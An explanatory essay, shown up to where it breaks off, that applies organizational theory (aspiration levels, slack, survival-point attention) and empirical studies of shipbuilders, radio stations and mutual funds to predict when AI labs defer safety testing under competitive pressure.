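# How AI labs trade off safety and capability goals under organizational pressure

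## How a company pursues two goals at once

Frontier developers, also called AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They want more capable models, and they also say they want to keep those models from doing harm. Preventing harm takes safety work, which consists of testing models, alignment research (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend), safeguards against misuse, security, and disclosure of risks. Both goals require the same staff, computers and time, so a company has to keep deciding which one to delay.

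In a typical case, a model is nearly ready, a rival released a better one last week, and the safety testers say they need four more weeks. The company can give them the four weeks, release the model with the tests unfinished, or compromise, for example by releasing it to a few customers. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), where it wrote that it worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

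Whether a company in this position waits or goes ahead depends partly on how organizations handle conflicting goals. Researchers have studied this for decades in shipbuilding, airlines, manufacturing and other industries, but their findings may not apply to AI labs.

### What safety work costs, and when it pays for itself

Safety work can slow a company's other work in mostly obvious ways. Some tests can begin only when the model is finished or nearly finished, so the release has to wait for them, and a bad result means fixing the model and testing again. The people who can design a good test for dangerous abilities could often be improving the model instead. Test runs and alignment experiments also use chips that could be training the next model or serving customers.

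Some safety spending also benefits the business. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and good security protects the company's most valuable asset. Other safety work has a much weaker business case. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what companies publish and why, considers techniques that assume a model may have intentions its maker does not want. Such work would make a model more useful only by making it feasible to deploy one that might be misaligned. The review speculates that companies might also dislike the publicity. One barrier to research on how several AI systems behave together is that it is hard to tell whose system caused a failure.

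Safety and capability goals conflict over some safety work much more than over the rest. A company that pays for better instruction-following has not shown that it puts safety first, since it would probably have paid for it anyway. Its decisions about work that mainly prevents harm are better evidence of its priorities.

### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and cooperate without ever fully agreeing on how to rank them. They rejected the simplest economic model, in which a firm has one goal, profit, and treats each decision as a calculation. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) puts this line at the center of their argument. At an AI lab, the coalition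 would include researchers who want larger training runs, product managers with launch dates, safety teams, investors and suppliers of computing power.

Side payments hold a coalition together. These can be money or authority, but Cyert and March thought that many of them are commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor some fields over others. The promise also changes the school's goals. A pledge to reserve computing power for a safety team looks like the same kind of side payment. So does a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Gibbons adds that members of an organization often cannot settle its decisions by contract. If that holds for AI labs, a policy commitment to the safety team depends on the bargain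 behind it, and a new bargain can undo it.

A company can write the ranking of its goals into its legal structure, as OpenAI tried to do. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which put a nonprofit parent in control, capped the returns of investors and employees, and legally required managers to put safety ahead of profits. According to Fan and Nguyen, the pairing of nonprofit and for-profit led to friction on the board, a "management coup", and departures from the superalignment effort, which was OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people. In late 2024 the company announced plans to overhaul the structure. This is one case, and an unusually public one, but it suggests that a company's members may not come to share a ranking of goals just because it is legally required.

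Firms can act without settling the disagreements among their members, which Cyert and March called the "quasi-resolution" of conflict. One method is to divide the work, so that the safety team handles safety, the product team handles the product, and neither has to weigh one against the other. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, conflict still arises when people have to decide something jointly, often because they share resources, and they differ in their goals or in how they see the facts. If the theory applies to AI labs, open conflict is likely over release dates, which are decided jointly, and computing power, which is shared.

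### Targets, attention and the search for a remedy

An aspiration level is the lowest result on a goal that decision makers count as success. Cyert and March, quoted in *Driven by aspirations, but in what direction?* (Kuusela, Keil and Maula, 2017), derived it from the organization's past goal, its past performance and the past performance of comparable organizations. For example, a shoemaker might earn 8 percent on its assets one year and 9 percent the next, while its rivals earn 12 percent that second year. It has then met its historical aspiration, which is based on its own past, but fallen three points short of its social aspiration, which is based on its rivals. A firm with strong profits may therefore regard itself as underperforming and change course, as INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* explains, drawing on the work of the organizational theorist Henrich Greve. An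 AI developer is in the shoemaker's position when its new model beats its last one but trails a rival's.

When a firm falls short of a goal, it looks for a remedy, a process Cyert and March called problemistic search. A radio station that loses listeners, for example, may try a new format. The search usually starts close to the problem and to what the firm already does, widens if nothing turns up, and stops at the first option that looks good enough. *Structuring the situation* (2023), a survey of the theory, counts well over 200 studies of how firms respond to shortfalls, most of them about profitability. There is much less evidence that the search begins nearby. Some problems have no nearby solution. A drug company with too few new products has to develop more before it can launch them, which means spending more on research and alliances.

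An AI lab that has fallen behind may be better or worse off than the drug company. Finding a better training method could take many months, while the nearly finished model needs only a few weeks of testing before release. If managers do start their search for a solution close to the problem, the test schedule is one of the first things they will look at.

Sequential attention means dealing with conflicting goals one after another instead of weighing them together. In a factory example from Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations*, managers under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers see to production first and the customers later. This avoids an argument, but *Content and process* quotes Greve's warning that the resulting decisions may be worse. An AI lab that worked this way would release a model now and finish the safety report next month. *When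 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI developers, describes competing firms' approach to catastrophic risk similarly, as "we'll deal with it when we get there". The order hardly matters for some goals, because a customer who waits still gets the product. But a safety test run after release cannot prevent harm that the model has already done, and a new shortfall may draw managers away before they get back to the test.

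Measurement probably shifts attention further toward capability. Firms turn goals into numbers to track them, and *Structuring the situation* notes that decision makers then tend to focus on the measured goal at the expense of the broader one they meant to pursue. Safety is harder to quantify than benchmark scores, user counts or revenue, and rivals' figures for these are often public. A safety framework with explicit thresholds partly corrects this, because a model can visibly fail to meet them. The same survey adds that managers may look beyond the numbers once a bad figure catches their attention, so this bias need not decide the outcome.

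### Why slack keeps the peace

Slack is whatever a firm has beyond what it needs to keep going, such as cash, staff time or unused computing power. A bakery with a second oven it rarely uses has slack, so it can take a wedding cake order without having to decide whether the cake matters more than the daily bread.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power. Its next training run needs 70 and the safety team asks for 15, so the company can meet both requests without deciding whether a unit does more good in training or in safety research. After a rival's release, managers conclude that the run needs 90, which brings the total to 105. Nobody's values have changed, but the company must now cut five units, and making that choice exposes a disagreement that its spare capacity had hidden.

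Kuusela and colleagues examined data on 530 American technology and communications companies from 1992 to 2014. Companies slightly short of their aspirations and with plenty of financial slack were more inclined to buy other firms, while those far short and with little slack were more inclined to sell parts of themselves. Qwest, a telecommunications company, had almost no slack when its performance collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and it had to sell several of its directory businesses. The study covers acquisitions and sales rather than safety, but it supports the general point that companies respond differently to the same kind of disappointment depending on what they have to spare.

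The theory is harder to apply to AI developers partly because money is only one kind of slack and does not quickly turn into the other kinds. A developer with billions in the bank may have no idle chips and no spare weeks before a launch. The theory also leaves open when firms use slack to reduce conflict and when they use it to innovate, as *Content and process* acknowledges. A rich developer might use all its spare capacity for a larger training run and reach the next deadline as stretched as before. A firm near its survival point, the level below which it would fail, may behave differently.

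### From other industries to AI labs

A brief search found no published study that fits an aspiration-level model to AI developers. The closest work explains similar behavior differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which the trailing firm always keeps advancing, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research has reached, then pauses until safety or the rival catches up. The leader calculates the best moment to stop rather than reacting to a missed target. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes low care to competition, compounded by firms' concern for their own survival. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea of "amoral drift" to OpenAI. The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and describes the slow loss of a social mission under market pressure and weak legal constraints.

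These accounts overlap with the behavioral one. When a developer hurries because a rival is ahead, either a race model or a social shortfall could explain it, so such cases are not evidence for one over the other. A developer that hurries because it missed its own growth target, with no rival ahead, would be better evidence for aspiration levels.

Most of the studies concern profitability, so it is less clear that firms adjust their aspirations in the same way for other goals, especially goals on which they cannot easily compare themselves with others. The findings should apply fairly well to capability, since labs publish scores on the same benchmarks, but it is less certain that they apply to safety.

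### Which decisions count, and what the public can see

Testing the theory on AI labs requires classifying their decisions. A deferral shortens, postpones, under-resources or overrules safety work for the sake of another goal. A safety-first decision delays, restricts, pauses or cancels a model or a training run for safety reasons. Both definitions depend on the reason for the decision. Cutting a test from four weeks to one to meet a launch date is a deferral, even if the model turns out to be harmless, but making the same cut because software now does the same job faster is not. A delay because chips arrived late is not safety-first, even if the company describes it that way. Releasing a model on time after it passes its planned tests fits neither category. One episode can include both kinds of decision, as when a company skips a safety test to launch sooner and later withdraws the model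 for safety reasons.

A company's reasons for its decisions are the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Leaks probably exaggerate conflict, because people who lost an argument have more cause to talk to a reporter than people who won it or never had one. Company statements err the other way, because a company has an incentive to describe a delay as caution and a shortened test as efficiency. Cyert and March expected people inside a firm to shade information to influence decisions, and their listeners to learn to discount it. Outsiders have to do the same. A company's admission that it rushed a test deserves more weight than its denial, and a critic's acknowledgment that a pause was real deserves more weight than the company's announcement of it.

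Some decisions are never made public. A manager may defer safety work by never proposing a test because everyone knows there is no time for it, and a research team may make a safety-first decision by quietly dropping a training run that looked dangerous. Newspapers would report neither, so counting the known cases cannot show how often labs choose one way or the other. Looking at when deferrals happen is more promising. If the theory is right, they should cluster when a developer has fallen short on capability or growth and has few spare resources. Even that comparison may be biased, since reporters scrutinize a company most when it seems to be in a hurry.

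## A model of when safety work is put first or deferred

To predict when a developer will defer safety work, an outsider first needs to know what its managers would count as falling short. Researchers in Cyert and March's tradition use formulas to calculate a firm's aspiration level, or target, and then measure how far the latest result is above or below it. Applying their formulas to AI labs is an inference, and the labs in the examples are invented.

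### How success raises the target

The usual formula for a historical aspiration is:

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1−a)·P(t−1)

A(t) is the new target, A(t−1) is the old target and P(t−1) is the last result. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old target carries over. Suppose a is 0.7 and a lab with a target of 100 on some capability measure scored 130. Its new target is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 130 = 109. A score of 105 would have been a success the year before, but it now falls 4 short. If the lab keeps scoring 130, its target rises to about 115, then 120, and so on toward 130.

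Whether the same result counts as good or bad can depend on how fast the target moves. If a were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the new target would be 127 instead of 109. A lab that scored 118 would be 9 points above the slow-moving target but 9 below the fast-moving one.

The evidence on how quickly firms adjust their targets is mixed. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found that values of a between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the measure of profit, best fitted the data on Japanese shipbuilders. This means the shipbuilders' targets moved quickly. But Greve (2002), in *Sticky Aspirations*, found that radio stations commonly adjusted their targets slowly, and more slowly still in competitive markets. In Greve's simulation, slow adjusters also performed better, and they became dominant when copies of the best performers replaced those that failed.

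Both studies inferred the targets from what firms did. *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination* (Luo and Shinkle, 2024) instead used the actual sales targets that 388 American public companies disclosed in their executive pay plans between 2006 and 2016. In 2016, for example, Tim Cook's full cash bonus at Apple depended partly on net sales of $215.6 billion. An extra dollar of sales last year was associated with a new target about 84 cents higher, while an extra dollar in the old target was associated with an increase of only about 5 cents. This suggests that firms adjust their targets to recent sales very quickly, but old targets and last year's sales were almost perfectly correlated in these data, so their effects are hard to separate.

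### Comparing the lab with its rivals

A social aspiration is usually the average of rivals' results. If three rivals score 110, 120 and 160, the average is 130. The lab that scored 118 is 12 points short of this social aspiration, even though it beat its slow-moving historical target of 109.

Cyert and March's original formula combined both kinds of comparison in one target:

A(t) = a₁·A(t−1) + a₂·P(t−1) + a₃·C(t−1)

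C is the performance of comparable firms, and the three weights add up to 1. Later researchers have disagreed about whether to combine the comparisons at all. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, tested three approaches, which would give the lab with a score of 118 three different verdicts:

- A weighted average puts, say, 80 percent of the weight on rivals, as Greve once estimated. The target is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 109 = 125.8, and the lab is 7.8 points short.
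- Separate targets leave the lab 9 points above its own past and 12 points below its rivals.
- A switching target counts only the rivals while the lab is below their average, so it is 12 points short. Once above the average, the lab would aim to beat its own last result by 5 percent.

Bromiley and Harris used these approaches to explain accounting misconduct, research spending and disagreement among analysts about future earnings. Separate targets did moderately better than switching ones, and both did much better than the weighted average. The average also implies, oddly, that a firm that has long outperformed its industry would aim to do worse than it just did. The best-fitting weight on rivals varied from 0.1 to 0.6 depending on the behavior, so there is no standard figure to use for AI labs.

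Luo and Shinkle found no detectable effect of rivals' sales on the average company's target. They mainly measured rivals' sales by the median firm in the industry, which may matter little to a company as large as Apple. Rivals mattered more in industries that were growing or changing quickly, and less in industries with many competitors. Frontier AI is growing and changing quickly and has few leading developers, so if the same patterns hold there, labs are likely to pay more attention to rivals than most companies do.

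The last step is to connect the gap, P − A, to behavior. Researchers let it have one slope above zero and another below. For a lab's tendency to defer safety work, D, this could be written:

D = D₀ + b₁·max(P − A, 0) + b₂·min(P − A, 0)

D₀ is the lab's usual tendency. Suppose it is 20, with b₁ at −0.2 and b₂ at −1. A lab 10 points above its target then scores 18, and a lab 10 points below scores 30. The slope is steeper below the target because, in this theory, managers want to repair a failure more than they want to extend a success.

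With separate targets, each gap has its own pair of slopes. If both gaps had the same pair, the lab that is 9 points above its own past and 12 below its rivals would score 20 − 1.8 + 12 = 30.2. Its progress offsets only 1.8 of the 12 points added by trailing its rivals. Adding the two effects is an assumption, though. Bromiley and Harris point out that the theory does not settle what a firm does when it beats one target and misses the other.

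### Watching the target or watching survival

A shortfall can make managers take more risks or fewer. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded that managers respond little to estimates of probability and a great deal to whichever performance target has their attention. In 1992 they proposed that attention shifts between the aspiration level and the survival point, where the firm would fail. In their account, as a shortfall grows, managers take bigger risks if they are focused on closing the gap to the aspiration level, but become more cautious if they are focused on avoiding failure.

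Under the simplest rule, managers focus on whichever is closer to the lab's current result, the target or the survival point. Suppose two labs each have a target of 100 and a result of 90. The first has a survival point of 40, so it is 10 points from its target and 50 from failure, and its managers focus on the target and take risks. The second has a survival point of 82, so it is only 8 points from failure, and its managers focus on survival. Managers switch focus at the midpoint between the survival point and the target, which is 70 for the first lab and 91 for the second.

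Slack lowers the survival point, because a firm with plenty of money, equipment and staff can endure several bad years. Slack therefore affects what managers worry about as well as what they can afford. Audia and Greve found support for the nearer-point rule among Japanese shipbuilders. In *Aspirations or survival*, Ross (2021) tested the role of attention in four randomized experiments. People who focused on a target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it, and a focus on survival reversed the effect. The experiments studied individual choices, so they are more direct evidence for the psychology than for the behavior of companies.

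Managers probably shift their attention from the target to survival gradually. *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period* (Lehman, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) describes managers dividing their attention between the two, with more going to survival as performance falls. A rough calculation can illustrate the effect, with the target still at 100 and the survival point at 40. A manager focused only on the target takes risk equal to the distance below the target, while one focused only on survival takes risk equal to the distance above the survival point. Managers divide their attention according to how close performance is to each point.

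| Result | Share of attention on target | Target-watcher's risk | Survival-watcher's risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5/6 | 10 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 1/2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 1/6 | 50 | 10 | 16.7 |

Risk-taking is highest when performance is between the target and failure, and lower near either one. *Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also predicts this pattern, but for a different reason. It argues that a larger shortfall makes a firm more eager to take risks but less able to, so the firm takes the most risk when it is moderately below target. The paper's experiments and company data supported this.

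When a firm's survival is threatened, people may try to save it through growth rather than become cautious. Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, followed 14,760 young professional services firms in Sweden. Owners whose firms were in danger were more likely to try to grow than to close, especially as the firms got older. Most of these firms started with fewer than two employees, so they are weak evidence about how a company with thousands would behave.

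### Adding a second goal

A lab near failure has no obvious cautious option, unlike a shipbuilder deciding whether to expand a factory, who can choose not to. Finishing its safety tests avoids one danger, but every week of delay uses up cash and gives customers time to leave. A model with only one goal cannot predict what frightened managers at such a lab would do.

The model therefore needs another rule: when a company is near failure, its managers favor the goal they believe will decide whether it survives. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found support for this among airlines, whose managers have good reason to fear a crash as well as bankruptcy. Under this rule, an AI lab near failure would put safety first if its leaders saw a safety disaster as the greater threat to its survival, and would defer safety work if they saw falling behind as the greater threat.

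Falling behind is probably a more familiar fear for lab leaders than a disaster. Signs of it, such as a rival's release or a senior researcher's departure, appear often, and leaders can easily imagine investors refusing to pay for the next training run. A disaster could also destroy a lab, through lawsuits or a government order to stop, but no leading lab has yet failed that way. Given March and Shapira's finding about probabilities, leaders may ignore the risk of a disaster because they have never experienced one, or a vivid near miss may frighten them even if the odds have barely changed.

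Some leaders may believe that the world is safer if a careful company stays at the frontier. They would see falling behind as a failure on both safety and capability, and might think it responsible to skip a test to keep up. Their lab might defer safety work under pressure even if they care more about safety than their rivals do. Leaders of the same lab may also disagree about whether falling behind or skipping safety work is the greater threat, in which case the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide.

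### Five predictions

1. A lab that is behind its rivals but has ample slack will tend to defer safety work. Its money keeps failure far away, so managers watch the target, and unfinished tests stand between them and the next release. The slack that matters here is mainly financial. A lab that also had idle chips and free weeks could catch up and finish its tests, so deferral is most likely when a lab is rich in cash but short of time or computing power. A rich lab that repeatedly let its tests run to the end while rivals pulled away would be evidence against the prediction.

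2. A lab near failure will favor whichever goal its leaders tie to survival. If they fear falling behind, safety work gives way. If they fear a disaster, they may delay a release that they badly need. This prediction is easy to rescue after the fact, because someone who sees a deferral can always say that the leaders must have feared falling behind. A fair test needs earlier evidence of what they feared, such as warnings to investors or the events that they treated as emergencies.

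3. Deferral is most likely when a lab is just short of its target. Skipping a three-week test can make up for being three weeks late, but it does little for a lab that is a year behind. Peter Madsen found a similar pattern among airlines, where accidents and lesser incidents were most likely when profits were close to target. Research on risk-taking in general agrees only in part, since it puts the peak moderately below the target. It is also unclear whether deferral should become rarer as the shortfall grows. Ref and colleagues' explanation is that struggling firms cannot afford big risks, but skipping a test costs nothing up front, so a struggling lab can do it as easily as a rich one.

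Deadlines may sharpen the effect. Lehman and colleagues analyzed 22,603 decisions in American professional football on fourth down, a team's last chance to keep the ball, when it can either kick or gamble on advancing. The data supported their prediction that risk-taking would peak when a team was partway below its target, and more sharply as the end of the game approached. A lab slightly behind schedule just before a launch resembles a team narrowly losing late in the game. The comparison is loose because a harmful release may be impossible to undo, whereas a losing team plays again the next week.

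4. A safety incident will draw attention to safety, but the attention will later fade. An incident is a shortfall on the safety goal, so managers look for a remedy, then move on once results seem acceptable again. The historical formula adds a more worrying reason. Suppose a lab regards two serious incidents a year as tolerable and then has ten. With a at 0.7, its new standard is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. Four incidents the next year would count as a success, although that is twice the number it tolerated before. Less attention is not always a bad sign, because the lab may have fixed the problem. The prediction holds only if safety work shrinks while the danger remains.

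5. For a lab well ahead of its target, the theory is split between caution and overconfidence. Lehman and colleagues describe slack as a third possible focus of attention. Managers who watch the target avoid anything that could cost them their lead, which would give a leading lab a reason to test thoroughly. Managers who watch their slack relax controls and experiment more, and might release products with little testing. Elizabeth Boyle and Zur Shapira found another reason for leaders to take risks in *The Liability of Leading*, a study of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and its Tournament of Champions. Leading contestants focused on their aspiration, while those behind shifted between aspiration and survival. According to the Huffington Post (2011), the researchers concluded that leaders take excessive risks to stay on top. A quiz contestant decides alone and plays for a single title, so this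 is suggestive at best. But a lab that regards first place as its target is never far above it while a rival is close behind.

### Choosing a measure of capability

All five predictions depend on knowing where the lab stands, and different measures can give opposite answers. Here is an invented lab's position on three of them:

| Measure | Own past target | Rivals' average | Result | Against own past | Against rivals |
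|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 70 | 80 | 76 | 6 above | 4 short |
| Weekly users (millions) | 300 | 150 | 280 | 20 short | 130 above |
| Revenue ($ billions) | 8 | 11 | 10 | 2 above | 1 short |

Because this lab fell short on some measures and did well on others, a critic could explain almost any deferral by pointing to a shortfall, and a defender could point to a success to argue that there was no pressure.

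If five labs all want to rank first on a benchmark, four of them will fall short however much their models' scores improve. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that even aiming not to be last keeps standards rising. The worst performer searches for something better until it overtakes another, which then has to start searching. In most versions of the model, the rank target that gives the best average performance becomes more demanding as conditions become less stable. Managers in a fast-changing field may therefore have a business reason to set high rank targets, which would leave more of them dissatisfied at any given time. The model covers only performance, not any harm the search might cause.

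For some labs, outsiders may learn more from user numbers and revenue than from benchmarks. A company that makes most of its money from subscriptions could worry more about a drop in users than about losing first place on a coding test. Bromiley and Harris compared six measures of performance across 18 combinations of outcome and method. Plain net income fitted best in 10 of them, while the standard return on assets, which researchers favor, fitted best in none. Managers may therefore respond more to a simple headline figure than to a better-designed measure.

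The best evidence of a lab's goal is a target it set before the decision, in a budget, a memo or a bonus plan. Public companies disclose some of these targets, but private ones seldom do, and outsiders often have to infer the rest from leaks and interviews. When the target is unknown, a prediction deserves more confidence if it holds whether the lab is pursuing benchmark scores, users or revenue.

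## Shipbuilders and pooled studies: do firms take more risk after falling short?

Most of these predictions assume that managers who miss a target take more risks unless they fear for the firm's survival. An older idea, threat rigidity, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981, holds that a threatened firm becomes cautious. They argued that managers who see poor results as a danger become anxious, take in less information and think of fewer options, so nobody suggests anything bold. Lola Lopes later explained the same caution more simply. Most people want security, she argued, and someone who is already losing wants to protect what is left.

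Freezing would not necessarily make an AI lab safer. Managers who stick to existing plans under threat may also keep a launch date they set before tests turned up a problem.

### Eleven shipbuilders

Audia and Greve studied which firms take risks after falling short and which hold back. They followed 11 shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges from 1974 to 1995, for a total of 178 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). They treated factory expansion as the risky choice. Demand for ships swings widely, shipyard machinery is specialized and hard to move, and the firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment, so a firm that expanded at the wrong time was stuck with the extra machinery and workers.

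They measured expansion by growth in the value of machinery, and also by a combined score for machinery, other fixed assets and number of workers. They measured profit as return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) and return on assets, and compared each with a target based on the firm's own past. The smallest firm, Naikai, had fewer than 600 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. These are the estimated effects of profits below target for firms at the two ends of the range:

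| Expansion | Profit measure | Smallest firm | Largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Return on equity | 0.74 | −2.67 |
| Machinery | Return on assets | 3.99 | −14.81 |
| Combined score | Return on equity | 1.30 | −1.27 |
| Combined score | Return on assets | 4.22 | −6.25 |

A positive number means the firm expanded less as its profits fell further below target, and a negative number means it expanded more. The numbers for return on assets are larger mainly because that measure varies much less from year to year. The first row implies that when return on equity is 10 percentage points below target, the smallest firm's machinery is worth about 7 percent less than it otherwise would be, and the largest firm's about 31 percent more.

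The evidence that small firms became more cautious is stronger than the evidence that large ones became bolder. All four estimates for the smallest firm are statistically significant, but the −6.25 for the largest could easily be chance. The average firm size was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates imply that a shortfall stops discouraging expansion at a size between 0.21 and 0.50, depending on the row, so an average shipbuilder might have become either bolder or more cautious. When Audia and Greve ignored size, a low return on equity seemed to have no clear effect on machinery, because the opposite reactions of small and large firms canceled out.

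The difference between small and large firms remained after Audia and Greve adjusted for operating cash flow, so a lack of cash alone does not seem to explain why small firms held back. They also tested whether expanding was riskier for small firms, and found that it significantly increased their debts and the share of their cash spent on interest. They found no such increases for large firms. But large firms generally expanded less than small ones, regardless of profits, which Audia and Greve attributed to slow communication and the many approvals needed for a decision.

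It is unclear which end of this range a frontier developer resembles. It may have thousands of employees and billions in the bank, yet spend so fast that it would fail within two years without new investment. Audia and Greve used the number of employees to indicate how much hardship a firm could survive, which could be a poor guide for such a company.

Rivals' profits had no detectable effect on the shipbuilders. Audia and Greve suggest that, because shipyards vary so much, managers saw other firms as too different for a useful comparison. AI developers are easier to compare.

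### Radio stations and six earlier studies

In 1998, Greve had studied how American radio stations, which are more alike than shipbuilders, decided to change format. According to a profile by INSEAD (2020), the business school where he teaches, he later turned to shipbuilding to see whether his findings held for larger and older organizations.

The radio study had 16,294 observations, and its main estimates appear in Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*. They imply that when a station lost one unit of performance relative to its rivals, the odds of a format change rose by about 21 percent if the station was still above the rivals' average and by about 5 percent if it was already below. When performance was compared with the station's own past, the increases were similar, at 18 and 6 percent. Stations in trouble changed format more often, but most of the increase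 came as they lost a lead, which does not fit the usual assumption that managers respond more to failure than to success.

Greve also separated the format changes by how risky they were. Audia and Greve report that poor performance made no difference for the riskiest kinds. In a later study, Greve similarly found that low performance led firms to spend more on research but not to launch more innovations. A lab that has fallen behind might likewise put more money into research without becoming more willing to release a model that worries its testers.

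Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies that showed how firms' risk-taking changed below the target. Four, including the radio study, found that firms took more risk as performance fell. The other two found that firms took less, although the researchers in both cases had predicted more.

The six studies defined poor performance in very different ways. One used the bottom fifth of firms, another used hospitals that had been below the industry average for two years running, and a third used firms whose sales had declined in at least four of seven years. Kent Miller and Wei-Ru Chen found that the tenth of firms with the worst scores on a measure of bankruptcy risk also took more risk as their performance fell. This counts against the idea that managers turn cautious near the survival point. Audia and Greve reply that a sample of only weak firms may contain too many of an unusual kind,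 which could distort the result. That is possible, but the same doubt applies to the study of firms with declining sales, which supports Audia and Greve's view.

### What the pooled studies show

Researchers have since combined the results of many more studies. Kotiloglu and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, covered 113 studies and argued that differences in the type of target, the action and the circumstances explain most of the disagreements. Blettner and colleagues (2023), in *Unfinished business*, covered 205 studies with 516 effects and nearly 3.4 million firm-years. They found an average correlation of −0.076 between performance below target and response, meaning that firms responded more the further they fell short.

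This effect is small. Shortfalls account for about 0.6 percent of the variation in what firms did, calculated by squaring the correlation. Suppose 100 firms are far below target, another 100 are only slightly below, and half of all 200 take some action, such as entering a new market. With this correlation, about 54 of the first group and 46 of the second would act. Knowing how far a lab has fallen behind would only slightly improve a guess about its next decision, even if labs behave like other firms.

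Blettner and colleagues' average also covers much more than risk-taking, including research spending, changes of strategy and the search for new options. They used simple correlations, without the original studies' adjustments for things like firm size, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

For firms above their target, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Blettner and colleagues also report an average of 0.087 among studies where firms responded more as they pulled further ahead, and −0.077 among those where they responded less. But they sorted the studies by the sign of the result, so the two averages had to have opposite signs. The pooled evidence therefore gives no reason to expect a leading lab to be more careful or more careless than others.

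The effect varies a lot, even in direction. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 263 effects from 156 studies and found averages from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the kind of target and the firm's age, owners and industry. An earlier version with 259 effects, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (2018), found stronger evidence that shortfalls lead firms to search for a remedy than that they lead firms to change what they do.

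Some of the variation may come from the people in charge. Blettner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.166 in studies that took account of a chief executive's education or specialism, but only −0.059 in those that took account of experience in the job. They had expected long-serving executives to be overconfident and slow to react. However, they compared groups of studies rather than groups of executives, and the studies may have differed in other ways. They also mention that managers can interpret poor results favorably and so see no need to act.

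The absence of unpublished results probably does not explain the average. Blettner and colleagues used a standard statistical method to estimate how many were missing from their sample, and the estimate was zero. But pooling studies cannot correct a mistake that most of them share, and critics have pointed to two such mistakes.

### A change is not always a risk

*Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2015) separates risk from change, though many researchers assume that a firm takes a risk whenever it makes a big change. The paper defines risk as how widely the possible results vary. A firm that buys a company it already partly owns is making a change but may be taking little risk. In a fast-moving market, a firm's risk can grow even if it changes nothing. The same could happen to an AI lab that kept the same four-week test while its models became far more capable.

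Data on 3,225 American mutual funds from 1980 to 2006 allowed the researchers to measure risk and change separately. They measured risk by how much a fund's returns varied, and change by how much the fund altered its trading, the concentration of its holdings or its fees. They also distinguished rivals at other companies from rivals within the same company. A growth fund at the investment company T. Rowe Price, for example, competes with growth funds at other companies, but its manager can also compare it with T. Rowe Price's other funds.

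Kacperczyk and colleagues found that fund managers took more risk when their funds trailed others at the same company. Managers whose funds trailed those of other companies made more changes, but this had no clear effect on risk once the researchers accounted for how funds compared within their own company. The researchers think managers took risks because they feared for their jobs. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger in recessions, when a fired manager would have trouble finding another job.

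Reckless managers might have ended up running weak funds, so the team also looked at 206 mergers between fund companies. A merger gives a fund new sister funds, which changes its standing inside the company even if its manager does nothing. On average, the funds' standing improved after a merger and their managers then took less risk, while the amount of change stayed about the same.

Kacperczyk and colleagues list the shipbuilding study among those that measured change and assumed it was risky. Audia and Greve would answer that they explained why expansion was risky and showed that it strained small firms' finances. This is a good defense of their finding about small firms, but it works less well for large firms, whose finances showed no significant strain. Mitsubishi may have expanded after a bad year because it could easily afford to, rather than because its managers had become more willing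 to gamble.

The mutual fund results also cast doubt on the prediction that a rich lab will defer safety work when it trails its rivals. Falling behind another company may lead a lab to reorganize or start new projects without making it less careful. The greater danger might come from a product manager who is losing staff and computing power to another team in the same company. The comparison is limited because a fund manager can change a portfolio alone, while releasing a frontier model usually requires several people to agree.

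### Missed targets or ordinary calculation?

The other criticism is that firms may not be reacting to targets. In rational choice theory, a firm picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a radio station expects a profit of 10 from its current format and 9 from another. After a bad year, it lowers its estimate for the current format to 8, so it switches. An observer who sees the station change format after a poor result concludes that it missed a target, although it never had one.

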